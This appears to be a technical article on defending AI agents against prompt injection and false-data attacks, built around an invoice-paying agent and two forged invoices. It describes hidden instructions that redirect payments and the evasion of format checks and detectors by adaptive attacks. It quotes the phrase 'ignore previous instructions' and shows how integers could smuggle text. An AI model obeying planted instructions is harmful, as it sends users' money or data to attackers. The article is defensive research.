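# Format checks and same-model review as safeguards against manipulated AI inputs

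## Manipulated inputs and the two common safeguards

Companies use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read emails, attached documents and web pages written by outsiders. The model often then acts on what it has read, for example by answering a customer or paying a bill. An outsider who knows this can word the material to steer the result. Developers commonly use two simple safeguards to check the model's output before it takes effect. A format check is ordinary code that tests whether the output has the required fields, types and permitted values. A reviewer is a model that approves, rejects or scores an output or a proposed action. In the simplest version, called same-model review, the reviewer is a second call to the model that produced the output.

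Format checks and same-model review are sensible responses to ordinary mistakes, such as a missing field or a misread figure. Whether they also help when someone has tampered with the input depends first on how a language model takes in text.

### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. It takes in a single sequence of tokens, computes which one is likely to come next, adds it to the end and repeats. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents the software has fetched. Developers label each part with its source and train models to rank the developer's and the user's words above fetched material. But the labels are also tokens, and the ranking is a learned tendency. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a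 paper on detecting planted instructions, explains that the same layers of the network process everything, with no hard boundary between instructions and data.

Older software had a related weakness called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to pass the form's contents separately from the command, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have such a clean fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no built-in separation between instructions and data. For example, if a recruiter's system uses a model to score job applications, a candidate can hide a line in a CV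 telling the system to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction.

That line is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in untrusted input to make a model depart from its task. Untrusted input is any text, image or file that someone other than the system's owner or user could have written or altered, which includes nearly every incoming email.

To find the mechanism behind prompt injection, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers on several models' internal activity. The classifiers estimated, for each token, whether a model was treating the text as the user's words, a tool's output or its own reasoning. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the researchers relabelled a whole conversation as user text. Style outweighed the label, as passages written in the style of the model's reasoning still registered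 as reasoning, at 85% on average, the same figure as with correct labels. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this kind of confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

An agent misled by planted text can do more damage than a chatbot, because it can take actions as well as produce text. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The software sends the model its context, which contains the system prompt, the user's request and everything gathered so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the address and text of a message to send or the account and sum for a payment. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and this repeats until the model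 determines that the task is complete. Because tool results enter the same context as the user's request, anyone who can get an email into an inbox the agent reads can put text in front of the model as it chooses its next action.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses such an agent to pay its supplier invoices. Harlow Paper, a supplier, emails an invoice for €4,180. The mail tool places the email and the attached invoice in the agent's context, and the model fills in a record with four fields: payee, account number, amount and reason for payment. A validator then runs a format check on the record against a schema, a written description of the required format. The payee must be text, the account number must have the right length and characters, and the amount must be a positive number below some ceiling. (Some systems enforce the schema earlier, through constrained decoding,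 which prevents the model from generating any token that would break it.) If the record passes, the software calls the same model again in a fresh session, supplies the invoice and the record, and asks whether to approve the payment. If the answer is yes, the money is sent without anyone at the company reviewing the payment.

Now take two forged invoices, each meant to send Harlow's €4,180 to a criminal's account.

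One manipulated input is an invoice with hidden instructions. The visible page is correct, including Harlow's real account number, but the file also contains instructions, which a human reader would not notice, for any AI system to enter a different account. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for security controls on agents, includes nearly the same scenario, and criminals have begun to try similar attacks. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security firm Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails imitated a cybersecurity company's invoices for about $88,000, included fake reply chains, and went mostly to financial controllers. They also contained invisible instructions aimed at agents that read email. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler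 had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The other forgery is a wrong-account invoice. It copies Harlow's layout, has the right amount, and shows the criminal's account number in place of Harlow's. It contains nothing hidden and no instruction. The agent reads the number and enters it, which is what the company asked it to do. Fraudsters used this trick on human clerks long before AI agents existed.

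If they work, both forgeries produce the same record: Harlow Paper, €4,180, a paper delivery, and a well-formed account number that belongs to someone else.

### Planted instructions, false statements and plain mistakes

The wrong-account invoice is a case of false-content manipulation, in which untrusted input contains no instructions, only false statements that the attacker wants the model to believe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the injection of malicious data separately from prompt injection, whereas Choi and colleagues classify their own false-data attack as a type of prompt injection. For judging safeguards, it is more useful to limit the term to instructions, because a defence can stop planted instructions but do little about planted data. Choi and colleagues planted data that imitated details an agent normally trusts, such as who had sent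 a message. Against state-of-the-art agent defences, this data succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for planted instructions.

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, offer a condition that helps to locate the difference. Write J(q, d) for the agent's decision, given a request q and outside data d. Suppose an attacker inserts into d some text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer. The decision should then stay the same:

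J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

A hidden instruction falls under this condition. It has no bearing on what the company owes Harlow or where Harlow banks, so an agent that changes the account number because of it has failed. The wrong account number is a harder case. If the task is to copy the number from the invoice, a different number on the invoice should produce a different record, so an agent can meet the condition and still pay the criminal.

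Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe a similar problem in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, using an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that cannot independently verify the approval will either act on forged approvals or, if its rules forbid relying on any of them, reject genuine ones. Software that looks for planted instructions helps little. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two such classifiers on 8,400 emails, half of which included a clause claiming authority that the user had not granted. The classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

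An ordinary error is a wrong output that nobody deliberately caused, such as when the model transposes two digits of Harlow's account number or reads €4,180 as €4,780. A company can estimate how often this happens on honest invoices by checking a sample, but that estimate doesn't predict the error rate when someone is manipulating the invoices. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, had five agents judge factual claims using retrieved passages. Without any attack, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. With one false passage in ten, 40.2% were wrong, and with five in ten, 57.9%, excluding cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are outdated, and the more useful finding is the gap between honest and manipulated inputs.

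Ordinary errors and attacks also have different results. An accidental error in an account number usually produces a number that belongs to nobody, so the payment fails, but an attacker supplies a working number and the payment goes through.

### Why tests on fixed attacks overstate safety

Claims that a defence works usually rest on an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many tests use a fixed list of attempts. AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark of this kind, gives an agent simulated tasks in settings such as banking and travel, and plants prewritten instructions in the data the agent's tools return. Real attackers can watch an attempt fail and revise it in response to the defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

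In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks (attempts by users themselves to get forbidden material out of a model). The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, though the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Two defences that mark up or rearrange the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard was the most resistant of four detectors that screen text for attacks, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human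 contestants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the earlier optimism partly to small test sets. Developers often use the same kinds of examples when they build a defence, so a good score may reflect familiarity with the test examples, and attackers aren't limited to those. Failed attacks also prove very little, even though a successful one proves that a defence can be broken. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, is unusually careful about this. An adaptive attack had no success against most of the configurations in the study, but the paper does not treat that as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

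*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can expose the problem with a small number of tries, learning only whether each one succeeds. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but it let through 28% of this attacker's attacks. Of five defences that had held the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent remained effective against this attacker. Progent restricts which tool calls the agent may make and does not try to recognise bad text. Attacks succeeded far more often when the user left the action itself open ("deal with this email") than when the user named the action and left only the details to the document. The invoice agent is therefore safer when its job is to pay invoices than when the company asks it to handle the whole mailbox.

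Models have become much better at resisting manipulated inputs since 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker, and *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the resulting model as highly robust. The fullest recent evidence is in a Google DeepMind report from November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write that fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025, and that attacks carried over from a public human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then ran a stronger adaptive attacker, powered by Gemini 4 Argon, against seven models in 100 scenarios, and counted a scenario as resisted only if every attempt in it failed.

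| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted, first 150 queries | Scenarios resisted, full budget (320 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The 66% is the share of scenarios, 34 in all, in which the attack succeeded at least once in up to 320 tries, so the success rate per attempt was far lower. The attack goals were also deliberately harmless. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to log some blood pressure readings. A model that would refuse an unexplained bank transfer may have no reason to refuse that, so its resistance to payment fraud could well be higher. The team had also switched off the safeguards that normally surround the Gemini models. In a smaller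 trial with those safeguards on, a version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 queries.

In the report's other tests, Gemini 4 Argon resisted all 100 scenarios at 150 queries when weaker Gemini models powered the attack. Its resistance fell to 87% only when the attacker was as capable as itself. Tests using only the weaker attackers would therefore have given a perfect score, and the next generation of attackers will presumably be stronger.

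The DeepMind test also counts an attack as successful only when the agent makes a specific tool call unrelated to the user's task. It would not count the wrong-account invoice, because the agent makes the payment its user asked for, to the account number on the page.

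## What a format check can and cannot establish

Constrained decoding, which applies the schema while the model writes the invoice record, gives a stronger guarantee about the record's shape than a validator that checks the finished record.

### How constrained decoding works

Developers usually write the schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing records in JSON, a text format made up of named fields and their values. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how software enforces the schema. Before generation begins, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts the schema allows. The model then generates one token at a time as usual, but after every token the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. The allowed tokens change as the record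 grows. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of a record but not halfway through a field name.

*From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) describes the list of legal tokens as a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry for each token the model knows. Let x be the text so far and v a candidate token. The mask M(v) is 1 if x followed by v can still be completed into a text that the grammar allows, and 0 if it can't. If the model gives v the probability p(v), the software samples from

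p′(v) = M(v) · p(v) / Σ M(u) · p(u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The division only makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again.

Suppose the agent is processing a manipulated invoice and has reached the account number, where the next digit is 4 in Harlow's real account and 7 in the criminal's. The invoice's hidden instruction has worked, so the model gives 7 a probability of 90% and 4 a probability of 5%. The other 5% is spread over tokens that aren't digits. The mask removes those tokens, which raises the probability of 7 to about 95%. The odds of 7 over 4 stay at 18 to 1, because both digits are legal and the mask never changes the relative probabilities of legal tokens.

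The method works very well for its intended purpose, which is to make output match a schema. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with the mask. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to apply the constraint that lets models generate text almost as fast as they do without it.

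### What the guarantee covers

*Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states that if the masking software is exact, every completed output belongs to the set of texts that the grammar defines. This guarantee doesn't cover whether generation finishes or whether the content is correct.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's guide for developers, warns that a response may not fit the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit before finishing. Where the schema lists permitted values, the output can also differ from them in capitalization without causing an error.

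Exactness depends on how much of the schema language the software supports. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on nearly 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software, and found that the best system supported twice as many as the worst. The commercial systems from OpenAI and Google handled comparatively few schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted, which suggests that the companies had chosen to support only what they could enforce. Those results are almost two years old, but gaps remain. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a schema sets a minimum or maximum for a number, whereas OpenAI's current guide to the same feature, *Structured outputs*, lists both as supported. The ceiling on the invoice amount could therefore be part of the mask with OpenAI's models but would need separate code with Anthropic's.

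Rules that connect one field to another are even harder to enforce. *How JSON Schema makes LLM output reliable* (JSON Schema, 2025), a post by a company that sells constrained decoding, lists several that no system could enforce during generation at the time, such as a rule that applies only if another field has a certain value.

A strict schema can also introduce errors. OpenAI warns that the model always tries to fit the schema, so it may make up values when the input has nothing suitable. If Harlow forgets to print an account number and the schema requires one, the mask forces the model to fill the field anyway. The developer can avoid this by permitting an empty value and telling the model when to use it.

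### Four properties of a record

A company might want four distinct things from the invoice record. The record is well-formed if it has the right fields, types and permitted values. It is internally consistent if its parts agree with one another, and true if it describes the world correctly. It is authorised if someone entitled to approve the payment has done so.

Here is the record that either forged invoice would produce, with a little more detail in the last field:

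| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Payee | Harlow Paper |
| Account number | A valid IBAN, belonging to the criminal |
| Amount | €4,180.00 |
| Reason for payment | 110 boxes of paper at €38 |

The record is well-formed, since every field is present and has the right type. It is also consistent, as 110 times 38 is 4,180. The account number passes its own check too. An IBAN, the international form of a bank account number, includes two check digits that depend on all its other characters, so if a clerk or a model swaps two digits, the number will almost always fail. The criminal's number passes because it belongs to a real account. Check digits protect well against slips, but anyone who has opened a bank account can supply a number that passes.

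The record is false because Harlow doesn't own that account. It is also unauthorised, because the company agreed to pay Harlow for some paper but nobody there agreed to send money to this account.

Whether a record is true is a separate question from whether the payment is authorised. A genuine invoice for paper that nobody ordered could lead to a record in which every detail is correct, including Harlow's account, even though the company has no reason to pay. A manager fooled by the wrong-account invoice may approve the payment, which would then be formally authorised even though the account number is still false.

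A record can also be a faithful copy of its source without being true. The record for the wrong-account invoice matches the page exactly. The invoice with hidden instructions still shows Harlow's real account number on the visible page, so anyone who compared the record with the page would catch the mismatch. A validator that receives only the record can't make that comparison.

### Why the forged record passes

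The case against relying on a format check has three premises.

1. A schema defines a set of allowed outputs, and a format check accepts an output if it belongs to that set.
2. The record the attacker wants has the same shape as a legitimate record, so both belong to the set.
3. The validator receives the record and nothing else.

The validator therefore accepts both records, regardless of how good the model is or how the attacker got the false number into the record.

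Even a cleverer program can't detect the fraud if its only input is the record. Suppose Harlow moves to a new bank next month. A record with the new account number would then be correct, but an identical record would be fraudulent if a criminal had opened that account. The program has to give the same verdict in both cases because the record doesn't show who opened the account.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, apart from gaps in what the software supports. The second can fail, because it depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the agent to email out the company's full customer database can't easily do that through a payment record, and a format can be too narrow to hold any instruction or secret. The invoice record isn't that narrow, because its last field is free text. But the attacker in this case doesn't need to get anything unusual through it, because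 the attacker wants the agent to send money to an account, which is what the schema exists to let it do.

### Do tighter rules close the gap?

A developer could fairly object that this problem applies only to loose schemas, since a system doesn't have to accept every well-formed account number. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends several layers of checks: a strict schema during generation, a second schema check before the tool runs, business rules such as a maximum payment, and logical tests such as whether a start date comes before an end date. The developer might argue that, with enough of these checks, the forged record would fail at least one.

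Some of these rules do very little here. A €5,000 ceiling usefully limits the company's loss on any one payment, but it lets €4,180 through. The attacker can choose an amount below the ceiling, and here Harlow's real bill is already below it. A rule that the quantities and prices must add up to the total catches a model that misreads a figure, but whoever forged the invoice wrote all of those numbers and can make them agree. A list of approved payees also fails if it contains only names, because the forged record names Harlow Paper.

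A list that pairs each supplier with its account number, by contrast, would stop both forgeries, so the objection is right that a rule in a validator can close the gap. But the rule works because someone at the company found out where Harlow banks and wrote it down, and the validator now compares the record with that knowledge. The third premise therefore no longer holds. The protection is only as good as the list, which depends on who keeps it and how it is changed. If the company lets the agent update the list whenever a supplier emails new bank details, an attacker can put a false account number on it by sending one more email.

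*Understanding JSON Schema* (Droettboom, 2023), the standard's introductory guide, makes the same division for reasons unrelated to attackers. It describes a schema as a way to set out the "surface structure" of data, and says any complicated format is likely to need a second stage of checking, in ordinary code, for what the data means. AWS similarly leaves to later layers any rule that depends on relations between fields, the state of other systems or values the model can't determine. The model can't determine Harlow's real account number unless someone supplies it from a source other than the invoice.

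The clearest evidence that outside knowledge is what prevents these errors comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tried to stop models from writing code that refers to things that don't exist. They had a small model write database queries under an ordinary grammar, which accepted any properly spelled name as a column. In a set of 90 queries chosen for difficulty, every query named a column that wasn't in the database. When the researchers had the software look up which columns existed and allow only those, models of any size could no longer invent columns. They also prove that no finite collection of grammars fixed in advance could do this without blocking some valid names, so the software has to look up the valid names while the model is writing.

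A query can use a real column and still retrieve the wrong data, and Zhang and colleagues leave it to the model to avoid this. The invoice agent has the same weakness if the schema lists every supplier's account as a permitted value without linking each account to a supplier's name. The agent could then pay Harlow's bill to another supplier. Such a fraud would be unusual but possible, since a supplier could be dishonest.

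There is a practical reason to check the output against such a list after generation, and to be wary of building the list into the mask. If the mask allows only approved accounts, the model can't write the criminal's number. It writes an approved number instead, the payment proceeds, and the company gets no error to alert it to the forged invoice. A validator that rejects the record produces an error that someone can investigate. AWS recommends an alarm for unusual numbers of failed checks. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre says that attackers usually need several attempts to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may be the first sign of one. The list may also be too long to build into the mask, since OpenAI permits at most 1,000 listed values in a schema and a large company may well have more suppliers than that.

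### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Format checks owe some of their reputation to the parameterised query, the cure for SQL injection. When staff look up suppliers by name on a web page, for instance, the software sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and the database fixes what the command does before it reads the name. The typed text then fills the placeholder as a value to compare with the names on file. If the text contains a command, the database searches for a supplier with that name and finds none. David C points out that this works because databases already distinguish instructions from data, so the fix only has to enforce the distinction. Even so, it spread slowly. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after years of break-ins.

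A language model has no such placeholder, because it receives the company's instructions and Harlow's invoice as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark the invoice as data, train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it, or screen it for suspicious phrases, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. The December 2025 statement expresses particular scepticism about lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

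A schema protects the payment software from the model's output. Because the account field can hold only letters and digits, nobody can use it to pass a database command to the payment software, and AWS is right to recommend strict schemas for that purpose. But a schema doesn't protect the model from a hidden instruction in the invoice. That instruction takes effect when the model reads the invoice, so the model has already chosen the wrong account by the time the schema applies.

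Even if someone invented an equivalent of parameterised queries for language models, it would not protect against false data. Parameterised queries stop a typed name from running as a command, but they don't check whether the name is correct. Similarly, a model that never mistook data for an instruction would ignore the hidden text in one forged invoice but still copy the wrong account number from the other.

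David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. The invoice agent is an example because it can move the company's money, while the person who emails an invoice can't. Engineers can usually fix this problem in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model. Designers should therefore limit what a confused model can do, preferably with safeguards that don't themselves rely on a model. A format check doesn't rely on a model, but it restricts only the action's shape and doesn't restrict the action's target.

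The statement also relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger who sends an invoice is entitled to ask for payment and nothing more. Under this rule, the model that reads the invoice could propose a payment but would have no tool for making one.

### A test of formatting against separation

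In March 2026, Cheng and Tsao of Trend Micro's TrendAI Lab, part of the security company, compared the two approaches directly in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026). They took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft contest in which people tried to trick an email assistant into sending messages its user hadn't asked for. The contest had collected 461,640 attempts against two older models. Keeping only the successful attempts and removing duplicates left 22,899 attacks. Cheng and Tsao ran all of these against a single agent with no added defences, built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and the open-source agent platform OpenClaw. The agent resisted 97.2% of them, and the remaining 649 became the test set for the later experiments.

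The first defence kept the single agent and had it summarise the emails as a JSON record with fields for sender, subject, body summary and action items. The second used privilege separation, a design in which the component that reads untrusted input can't take consequential actions. One agent read the emails and could only store a free-text summary, and another could send email but saw only that summary. The third defence combined the two, so the reading agent passed a JSON record to the sending agent.

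| Scenario | Attacks | Succeeded with JSON alone | Succeeded with two agents | Succeeded with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of 2 emails | 149 | 6 (4.0%) | 1 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Summary of 10 emails | 211 | 30 (14.2%) | 1 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Question answered from retrieved emails | 116 | 7 (6.0%) | 0 | 0 |
| Theft of a budget figure | 173 | 49 (28.3%) | 0 | 0 |
| All | 649 | 92 (14.18%) | 2 (0.31%) | 0 |

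JSON formatting alone did worst against attacks meant to send information out of the company. That makes sense because the single agent still read the attack and had the email-sending tool, so it could comply with the attacker and also write a well-formed summary. Separating the agents took that tool away from the one that read the attack.

With both defences in place, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries. Cheng and Tsao argue that it arrived without the persuasive framing that would have made the second agent act on it. They may be right, but the result then depends partly on how the second agent behaved. The defences guarantee only that the first agent can't send email, whatever it reads. The second agent can still send email, and in most runs it read content the attacker had planted. Cheng and Tsao accept that the defence would weaken if attackers learned to write instructions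 that survive in the JSON fields, and a field for action items looks like a promising target.

The test included a validator that searched each summary for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It only logged what it found, so every summary went through. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a blocking validator would have worked. The 14.18% came from asking for a particular format. The 63.7% appears to come from the validator's logs. If so, it is a rough figure, because the validator's rules would miss a reworded instruction and could count a harmless email address.

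No one adapted the attacks to the defences either. Contestants had written them for other models, in a contest with a different set-up, and Cheng and Tsao say that they didn't test attacks designed to survive a JSON summary or a handover between agents. The zero in the last column should carry little weight as a forecast, because defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks have often failed when Nasr and colleagues and others adapted the attacks. The zero also isn't clearly better than the result in the column beside it, since a difference of two attacks in 649 could easily be chance.

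The way the researchers chose the attacks matters most for the JSON result. All of the attacks in the test set count as successes against the undefended agent because the set consists of attacks that had just beaten it. Models vary from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks probably succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try, even with no defence. Cheng and Tsao do not report rerunning the attacks without the defence, so nobody can tell how much of the drop from 100% to 14.18% came from the formatting.

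If all 22,899 attacks were equally good, each with a 2.83% chance of success, and the 649 were simply the lucky ones, rerunning those 649 against the undefended agent would have produced about 18 successes. With JSON formatting, 92 succeeded. Unless the formatting helped the attackers, the 649 must therefore include attacks that are stronger than average, and their true success rate against the undefended agent lies between 14% and 100%. The sevenfold improvement that the paper reports for formatting is the most it could be, and the real benefit could be close to nothing. The result for two agents is more reliable, because 2 successes is well below even the 18 expected if all attacks were equally good.

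Using one model to read Harlow's email and another to make the payment would protect the invoice agent against some attacks. A hidden instruction to forward the company's files, for example, would reach a model that can't forward anything. But every attack in Cheng and Tsao's test required the agent to send an email nobody had requested, whereas the forged invoices require only a payment the company already wants to make. The reading model would pass on a record with Harlow's name and the criminal's account number, and nothing in that record would look unusual, because the paying model normally receives a payee and an account number.

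## When a restricted format does give a guarantee

A schema on the invoice record does little against an attacker because the model that fills in the record has already read the attacker's text. A schema can do much more under privilege separation, where it can check what passes from the model that reads untrusted input to the model with tools. This limits what an attacker can communicate to the model with tools, and if the format is narrow enough, the limit holds however the attacker words the input.

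### Privilege separation in operating systems

This design is older than language models. OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer over a network, once ran with a system administrator's full powers throughout each connection. It needed those powers for only a few operations, but a bug elsewhere in its code could give an attacker all of them. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described how they split the program in two. An unprivileged process handles all the network traffic and has no access to the computer's files until the user has logged in. A privileged process, the monitor, performs a short list of operations when the unprivileged process requests them.

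The monitor checks each request against a table of those permitted at that stage, and shuts down if the request isn't listed. Provos and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process will try to exploit the requests themselves, so each should reveal as little as possible. For example, the unprivileged process can't request the server's private key, but it can request a signature made with that key.

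The split also limited the damage from some errors in earlier versions of OpenSSH that were unknown when the team made the change. It doesn't rely on anyone recognising an attack, because whoever takes over the unprivileged process gains only that process's powers.

### One model that reads and another that acts

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applied the idea to language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools, and the developer assumes an attacker may take control of it at any moment. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between the two models.

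The quarantined model's text must never reach the privileged model, because a model whose input contains an injection may repeat it. The controller therefore stores the text under a name and passes only the name to the privileged model. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the email into the quarantined model's prompt, stores the reply as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show $VAR2 to the user, without having received the text of either the email or the summary.

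*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses this pattern with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In the version Dongol studies, the agent's plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted, so an injection can't add a tool call. It can only make the quarantined model's answer wrong, and that can still do harm. In one example, the agent gives the quarantined model an outsider's email and the user's private notes, asks for a reply, and sends that reply to the outsider. An injection in the email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its reply.

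The invoice agent would have a similar problem. The controller could store the account number from Harlow's invoice as $VAR1, and the privileged model could order a payment to $VAR1 without reading the number. If the number were the criminal's, the criminal would get the money. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that also checks where each piece of data may go.

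Developers don't always follow the rule against passing text. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises untrusted content for the agent with tools. Whether an attack succeeds then depends partly on how that agent reacts to the summary, as in Cheng and Tsao's two-agent test.

### Letting a few types of value through

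If the privileged model can't read anything from untrusted input, it can't base decisions on that input either. This is a problem for an agent that fixes software bugs, for instance, because it has to know which file a bug report is about. Willison allowed one exception, in which the privileged model can read an answer from a fixed set of categories after the controller checks that the answer is one of them.

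*Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extended that exception into a general method called type-directed privilege separation. The quarantined model may send the privileged model integers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer wrote. It can send several of these at once. It can pass free text only as a variable that the privileged model can't read.

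The argument that this stops prompt injection has three premises:

1. The acting model learns about the untrusted input only through values of the permitted types.
2. Ordinary code enforces those types, even if an attacker completely controls the model that reads.
3. No permitted value, or combination of values, can work as an instruction to the acting model.

If all three are true, nothing an attacker writes can give the acting model an instruction. This is a much stronger claim than a low attack success rate, because it holds even if the attacker has compromised the reading model. Better wording or a more capable attacking model therefore gives the attacker no further advantage.

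The first premise is easy to break by accident. A controller might reject a badly formed answer and then send the acting model an error message that quotes it, which would let the attacker's text through. Willison called the original pattern "pretty bad" partly because one mistake that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text can undo all the protection. The pattern also makes the software more complicated.

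### Counting what an attacker can choose

The third premise depends on how many different messages the format allows. Suppose the company uses a quarantined model to sort its incoming mail. For each email, the model reports whether it contains an invoice (yes or no), which of five departments should handle it, and how urgent it is on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale has 11 values, so the number of possible records is

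2 × 5 × 11 = 110

There are 110 possible records, so a record can carry at most log₂ 110, or about 6.8, bits of information, where a bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely answers. No email can produce a record outside those 110, so someone at the company could list them all and decide what should happen in each case. In the worst case, perhaps, a junk email goes to the top of a department's queue, or the system sets a genuine invoice aside and the company pays it late. The company may find both acceptable.

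By contrast, a 200-character free-text field allows too many possible messages for anyone to inspect them all. If each character is one of the 95 printable ASCII characters, the field's capacity is 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that uses the same idea and labels data by how trusted and how confidential it is. FIDES also ranks data types by how much information they can carry, with yes/no values below choices from a list and free text above both. A company's policy can then let a yes/no answer from an untrusted email influence an action while blocking free text from the same email.

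For example, suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planning model reads that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. Costa and colleagues did not test these restricted answers because few of the tasks needed them, so the experiments provide no evidence about how well restricting answers works.

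A low capacity doesn't by itself make an answer safe to act on. If the agent pays whenever a field says "approved", an attacker needs to control only one bit to get the full invoice amount. The calculation gives the number of cases to consider, but the designer still has to decide whether the worst one is acceptable. The number of cases also grows quickly when an agent acts on several records together. Ten emails in the sorting example allow 110¹⁰ combinations, or about 68 bits, and a combination could be harmful even if each record is harmless on its own.

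Even a yes/no answer can leak a secret if the quarantined model has access to one. In another of Dongol's examples, that model sees both the user's private notes and an outsider's email, and the agent sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. An injection can make the answer depend on the notes, which reveals one bit about them. The simplest precaution is to give the quarantined model only the document it needs to read.

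### When numbers can carry text

A large enough integer can contain an instruction, because computers store text as numbers. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't, because instructions need free text. Their argument is convincing for a score from 0 to 10 but wrong for integers in general. A 64-bit integer, a common size in software, can hold eight characters of ordinary English text. The injection used against the paper's calendar agent is about 200 characters long, so a list of 25 such integers could hold all of it. If the format sets no upper limit on an integer, a single one would be enough.

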